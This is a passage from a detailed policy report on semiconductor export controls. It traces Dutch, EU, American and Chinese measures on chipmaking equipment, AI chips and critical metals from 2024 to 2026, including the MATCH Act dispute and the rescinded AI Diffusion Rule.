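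Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, said she had decided on the measure "for reasons of security" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Two days before the announcement, an MP had asked whether the government wanted to limit ASML's exports to China. Klever (2024) answered no in her written reply of 4 October, calling the measure country-neutral and saying that it served to control exports, not to restrict them. Her description is accurate for the text, which names no country, but gives little indication of how the measure works in practice. Bits&Chips had reported in 2023 that the industry expected refusals for Chinese customers, and Reuters attributes the Dutch requirements to American pressure to limit shipments to China.

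A third version took effect on 1 April 2025. According to Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), it added:

- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers;
- systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm;
- equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning wafers;
- any equipment that makes a controlled immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour;
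- computational lithography software for DUV masks.

The last item covers more than Wassenaar's 2019 entry on such software, which applies only to EUV masks. ASML told Reuters that it expected no effect on its business beyond its December 2024 guidance.

### Parallel lists and the American exception

By then other governments were writing lists too. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch, France introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductor items in February 2024, followed by Britain in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system" and also covered additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Readers can tell the new entries from the old on the British list because the UK government prints a code letter, such as W for Wassenaar,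 under each entry that comes from an international regime.

The United States followed on 6 September 2024 with controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, additive manufacturing and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. The expanded Dutch rule took effect on 7 September and further Japanese controls on 8 September. The consecutive dates strongly suggest that the three governments coordinated.

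The American rule contained a licence exception, applied item by item, for countries with equivalent controls. For example, an American company can ship a controlled etching machine to Japan without a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security has found that Japan controls the same machine in the same way. The company must apply for a licence to ship the machine to a country without such a control. According to Junusova and Reinsch, the exception covered 24 technologies and eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though not every country qualified for every technology.

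This gives a government a commercial reason to copy the American entry, since its companies then get American equipment faster. It also requires no treaty negotiations. The United States judges whose controls are equivalent, whereas under Wassenaar's consensus rule it had one vote among 42.

South Korea, a Wassenaar member with two of the world's largest memory-chip makers, was not among the eleven. It did join the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative of December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI and chips (Digital Policy Alert, *Pax Silica Declaration*). Taiwan has no vote in Wassenaar but adopts controls similar to the Wassenaar list, and the foreign direct product rule already covers the AI chips that TSMC makes there.

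### How the EU listed what Wassenaar had not

Separate national lists are a particular problem inside the EU. According to the explanatory note to the 2023 Dutch rule, moving a machine to another EU country does not count as an export. In principle, a dealer could therefore take a machine from the Netherlands to a member state without such a rule and ship it to China from there. This would be hard with a lithography machine that ASML's engineers have to install, but much easier with smaller equipment or software. Article 10 of the EU's dual-use regulation partly addresses this by allowing one member state to require a licence for items on another's national list. The Commission publishes these lists together for that purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

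A common list would close the gap, but the Commission cannot add items freely. Article 17(1) of the regulation allows it to amend the list only in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. For years, the usual reading was that this meant changes the regimes had adopted. According to the law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), the Commission's White Paper of January 2024 suggested that if most participating states support an entry and Russia blocks it, the EU governments among those supporters can still commit themselves to it.

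They did so the following year. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission sent the documents to the European Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the new list on 8 September. The list entered into force on 15 November, after a period in which the Parliament and the Council could object.

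The argument is ingenious but somewhat strained, because Wassenaar had made no decision for the member states to accept. Their participation in the arrangement is its only link to the new commitments. One of the 27, Cyprus, does not participate, which may be why the Commission wrote "also". The Commission still relied on all 27 governments accepting the commitments, so any one of them could presumably have held up the list, much as Russia holds up Wassenaar's.

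The Commission put the new entries in a "500 series" so that exporters can distinguish them from entries adopted by the regimes. The series includes the Dutch formula for lithography machines, with its K factor of 0.25 and overlay limit of 1.50 nm. The EU did not adopt the band up to 2.40 nm, so the NXT:1980i seems to remain controlled under Dutch law rather than EU law. For AI chips, entry 3A501.a.16 uses the American measure, Total Processing Performance, and sets the limit at 6,000.

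The EU entry covers NVIDIA's B300, which Wassenaar's formula does not cover and whose TPP is nine times the EU limit. The older A100 is just above the American threshold of 4,800 but below the European one. The EU entry has no test of performance density, so it does not cover the small, dense chips that the United States brought under control in 2023. Since Europe makes few AI chips, the entry applies mainly to imported chips that someone wants to re-export.

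In July 2026 the Commission described this use of its powers as routine. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) mentions member states' commitments alongside the regimes' decisions and asks for the power to amend the list to continue for another five years. The next update, announced on 14 September 2026, took effect on 20 November. According to *Check your material master*, from the customs-software company AEB, the update added equipment for EUV lithography, for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning single wafers, and extended the list of controlled chips. The Dutch rule had covered molybdenum and ruthenium deposition since April 2025, nearly 20 months before the European update took effect. The lithography formula had taken 26 months to move from the Dutch list to the European one.

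### What Wassenaar itself agreed

The arrangement continued to update its control lists at its plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025, under a Japanese chair. It revised the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that it judged no longer militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions neither AI chips nor chipmaking machines, but it gives only examples of the changes. Three weeks before the plenary, 26 of the participating states had begun to apply the EU's 500 series.

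South Korea took over the chair for 2026. The next plenary was due in Vienna that December and was to mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary. No statement on its outcome appears to have been published by 5 December 2026.

### Proposals for a successor

In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", the arrangement without Russia. Junusova and Reinsch see no practical way to expel Russia. The founding documents contain no procedure for expulsion, and a decision to create one would need Russia's vote. An attempt might also alienate other members, and several could leave.

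The members could instead found a new regime without Russia. However, many of them have written the Wassenaar lists into national law and would have to replace those references. European governments also worry that a body founded to control chips would look like an alliance against China. The German machine builders' association VDMA wanted Wassenaar members to implement the proposals already discussed, regardless of Russia's vetoes, while two Swedish industry associations called for a separate EU regime.

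In *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control*, André Brunel (2024) argues for a binding treaty on advanced chips between the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of the relevant companies are in these six, and a treaty could oblige them to refuse the same sales, which Wassenaar has never done. But none of the other five recognises Taiwan as a state, the US Senate would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority, and the members would first have to agree on a policy towards China. If they did agree, parallel national rules would already achieve much of what the treaty would.

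Junusova and Reinsch think the American licence exception is the more likely future, perhaps with small groups of technology-producing states modelled on the G7. It is the quickest method, but it lacks Wassenaar's system for sharing licence refusals, which applies only to items on the arrangement's own lists. If only national lists cover an item, Japan might not learn of a Dutch refusal unless the two governments have agreed privately to inform each other.

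György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, made the case for the existing arrangement at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in August 2026. In his *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), he calls the control lists "a public good", free for any country to use, and says the arrangement regularly talks with 45 partner countries that are not members. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Junusova and Reinsch also find that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls. For a country without its own specialists in lasers or machine tools, a list that 42 governments have checked is worth copying even if its entries on chips are out of date.

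The newer lists also depend on Wassenaar. The Dutch rule controls items that the Wassenaar-based part of the EU list leaves out, and the 500 series follows the same categories and numbering. The EU's legal argument depends on Wassenaar most directly, because the Commission can act only on commitments that governments accept as members of a regime. If those governments left Wassenaar before founding a replacement, the Commission would lose its basis for adding any more chips or machines that Russia had blocked.

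## From December 2024: the dispute over whether allies must match American rules

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule, which already covered AI chips made in Taiwan, to certain chipmaking machines bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The new version covers a listed machine if its maker used American technology to build it, or if it contains a chip made with American technology. Almost all modern chips are made that way and almost every machine contains one, so the rule could in principle apply to any foreign machine of the listed types.

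The agency then exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and relied on their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel did not get the exemption. A South Korean company that sells a listed cleaning machine to a Chinese plant therefore needs an American licence, while a Japanese competitor needs only a Japanese one. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor, and added 140 names to the Entity List of foreign companies that American exporters need a licence to supply.

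### Who may service a machine in China

The exemption left US and allied companies under different maintenance rules. Lithography machines lose accuracy without regular calibration, spare parts and software updates. American rules introduced in October 2022 bar US companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants, and Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from Chinese customers within days. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service their machines in those plants, though some parts and software need Dutch or Japanese licences.

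China meanwhile became the largest buyer of chipmaking equipment. Its plants spent $49.6 billion in 2024, about 42% of the world total, according to the industry association SEMI. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House select committee on China, looked at the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Their sales to China came to $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of their revenue, up 66% from 2022. Most of these sales were legal, and some were probably stockpiling by customers who expected tighter rules.

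China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, from 36% in 2024 to nearly a third in 2025, and the company expects about 20% for 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Export controls are only part of the reason, because AI has also increased orders from elsewhere. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, described Chinese demand as still strong.

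### What the MATCH Act would require

A bill in the US Congress, the House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set allies a deadline to match American rules. According to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), members introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, and it has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors.

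As drafted for introduction, the bill would keep certain machines out of China altogether, including every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay, and equipment for cryogenic etching, for depositing cobalt, and for making the vertical connections through stacked chips. The agencies would add other machines that China does not yet build in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Dutch law already requires a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm, so the bill would add only older models to that list. It would have a much greater effect on licensing decisions, because the Dutch government can approve a sale under its own rules, whereas the bill requires a "policy of denial".

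Chinese plants that make advanced chips would lose access to nearly all foreign equipment and servicing, which includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The same would apply to any plant that SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, even if it makes only older chips. Existing plants with foreign owners, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt.

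The bill sets out this timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

1. The Commerce and State Departments open talks with the allied supplier countries immediately. Within 60 days they list the machines and plants that the act covers.
2. Within 90 days they tell Congress which allies have not adopted the controls, and which incentives might persuade them.
3. By day 150 they must either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name those that do not. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps to align.
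4. For the countries they name, they must issue American rules. These can claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict the American components inside them, or do both. Servicing a covered plant would need a US licence, which the agencies would refuse.
5. They may lift the rules for a country that aligns later. If it then weakens its controls, they must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that it has. The act expires after five years.

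The power over components matters a good deal for ASML, because its subsidiary Cymer builds lasers in San Diego for its DUV machines. The deadline is also tight. In 2023 the Dutch government took about six months to put its first controls into force after announcing them, even though it had already agreed to them.

### The arguments over matching

The sponsors argue that uneven rules let China buy from allies what Americans may not sell, so American toolmakers lose sales and China gets its machines anyway. American Compass, a conservative policy group, joined two others in urging House leaders to keep the stronger controls in the defence bill, arguing that China is actively exploiting the gaps. The sponsors can also point out that more than three years of diplomacy have lengthened allies' control lists without closing the gap in servicing.

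A technical argument for acting soon is that servicing by American and allied companies speeds up the development of China's new immersion machines, which are not ready for production (Chiu, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, 2026). A working production line is presumably the best place to test a new machine, and foreign engineers help keep the rest of the line running. But Chiu also argues that existing American rules offer a response, which weakens the case for a new law.

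American toolmakers have lobbied since 2022 for multilateral rules that also bind their competitors. The MATCH Act would give them this, but it would also widen the controls on their own sales. Looser rules that applied equally to them and their competitors would suit them better.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules, and that extraterritorial measures "run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Commission has also objected to this reach. The Dutch have a strong point, since they wrote controls at Washington's request and extended them twice. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement each state decides on its own licences, and the bill would take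 that decision away from the Dutch government even for machines already on the Dutch list.

ASML objects to the MATCH Act on commercial and strategic grounds. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the act puts up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to risk their output on untested domestic machines while they can buy from ASML. Losing that option would make them the domestic toolmakers' first serious customers.

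How fast this would happen depends on the machine. Chinese companies such as AMEC and NAURA already compete in etching and cleaning, so a ban on foreign equipment for those steps would give them orders they can fill. Immersion lithography is harder to replace, and withdrawing ASML's engineers would probably hurt Chinese plants for years before a substitute was ready. The sponsors' case is therefore strongest for ASML's machines, but restricting those would also do the most diplomatic damage.

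The Netherlands formally moved closer to the United States in June 2026, when it joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip supply chains that South Korea had signed earlier. The declaration does not require signatories to adopt particular export controls, so joining did not commit the Dutch to matching American rules. It also did not protect them from the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

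### The bill's place in the defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and members attach bills to it that might not get a vote by themselves. The newsletter item *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Senate's version was set to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The bills' prospects improved in November, when a spy scandal forced out NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson then saw a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026).

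On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that they had softened the MATCH Act during the talks. ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which the earlier text had banned. The allies would still have 150 days to align their rules with America's.

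The compromise does not resolve the Dutch objection to extraterritorial rules, since the US government would still decide whether a Dutch company may repair a Dutch-made machine. Neither chamber has voted on the final package yet. The year before, negotiators dropped another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence act after NVIDIA lobbied against it.

### AI chips: from three tiers to five countries

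The United States has needed allied legislation less for chips because of the foreign direct product rule, and the dispute there has been over who may buy them. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted buyers into three tiers.

| Tier | Destinations | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
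|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and Singapore | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Refusal as a rule |

The standard allowance for a Tier 2 country was about 50,000 H100 chips over three years, at a TPP of 15,832 each. A company from a Tier 1 country could get approval to build data centres more freely elsewhere if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1.

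The rule split Wassenaar's 42 participating states across all three tiers, with 18 in Tier 1, 23 in Tier 2 and one, Russia, in Tier 3. It also divided the EU, with ten member states in the first tier and seventeen in the second. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič protested on the day of the announcement, arguing that it was in America's own interest to let the whole EU buy AI chips without limits.

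The same rule introduced the first American control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a control on chips achieves little if the weights leak. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those with published weights. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in Tier 1 countries could generally receive the weights without applying for a licence.

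None of this took practical effect, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In December 2025 it also agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, even though that chip has the same TPP as the H100 and so is far above the American threshold. The government still reviews these sales case by case, but NVIDIA has stopped selling the H200 to China. An ally pressed to refuse every application for an older lithography machine could fairly cite the H200 decision.

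The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the 2025 rule until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This removes the worldwide licence requirement and other changes the rule made, apparently including the control on model weights. The agency chose to replace them with narrower controls on rented computing power and on countries where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

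Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one abroad. Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants to buy 10,000 B300 chips and rent most of them to a company based in Beijing.

- Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to which advanced AI chips now need a licence. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States is exempt if it meets reporting requirements.
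- The rental needs a licence of its own. An exporter who knows that a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company a "significant volume" of computing power must apply, wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it.
- If the operator finds its Beijing customer only after the chips have arrived, the operator must apply for the licence itself. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to do so.

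The agency will judge the applications on rented computing case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. None of the five is a Wassenaar participating state. Singapore was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, but membership of this American-led group did not secure easier access to American chips.

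### How many chips China gets anyway

Estimates of AI chip smuggling vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist relied mainly on public reports and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported. If all the chips were comparable to the H100, the median would be nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country over three years.

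The *Financial Times* used a different method in July 2025, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that at least $1 billion of banned NVIDIA chips had reached China in the previous three months. Figures from court cases are firmer but much smaller. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which would be roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. The true total is almost certainly higher than prosecutors can prove, but nobody knows by how much.

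Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that computers with NVIDIA chips are being smuggled into China. Two bills accompany the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad, and the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

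### China's objections and its own controls

China argues that small groups of suppliers should not decide which technology everyone else may buy. China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, but its application to the Missile Technology Control Regime failed, and it has never been part of Wassenaar. At the United Nations, it sponsored a resolution on the peaceful use of technology that expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, and passed a follow-up a year later. Most Western governments voted against it because they saw it as an attack on the export control regimes. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that many other governments support China's complaint. When the Senate moved to put the three chip bills into the defence act, Beijing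 denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China also restricts exports. Since August 2023 its exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American rule on foreign-made machines, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licence requirement.

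In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and in parts of chipmaking machines. On 9 October 2025 it announced broader rules, which would have required a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Applications would have been reviewed case by case where the end use was making chips of 14 nm or below. When Beijing and Washington agreed a truce that autumn, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April requirement in force.

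Beijing's October rules closely followed the American model. Washington had already claimed authority over some Dutch lithography machines because they contained a single American part, and Beijing's rules would have applied to the same machines because of their magnets. ASML could have needed permission from The Hague, Washington and Beijing to deliver one machine to a customer in Taiwan.
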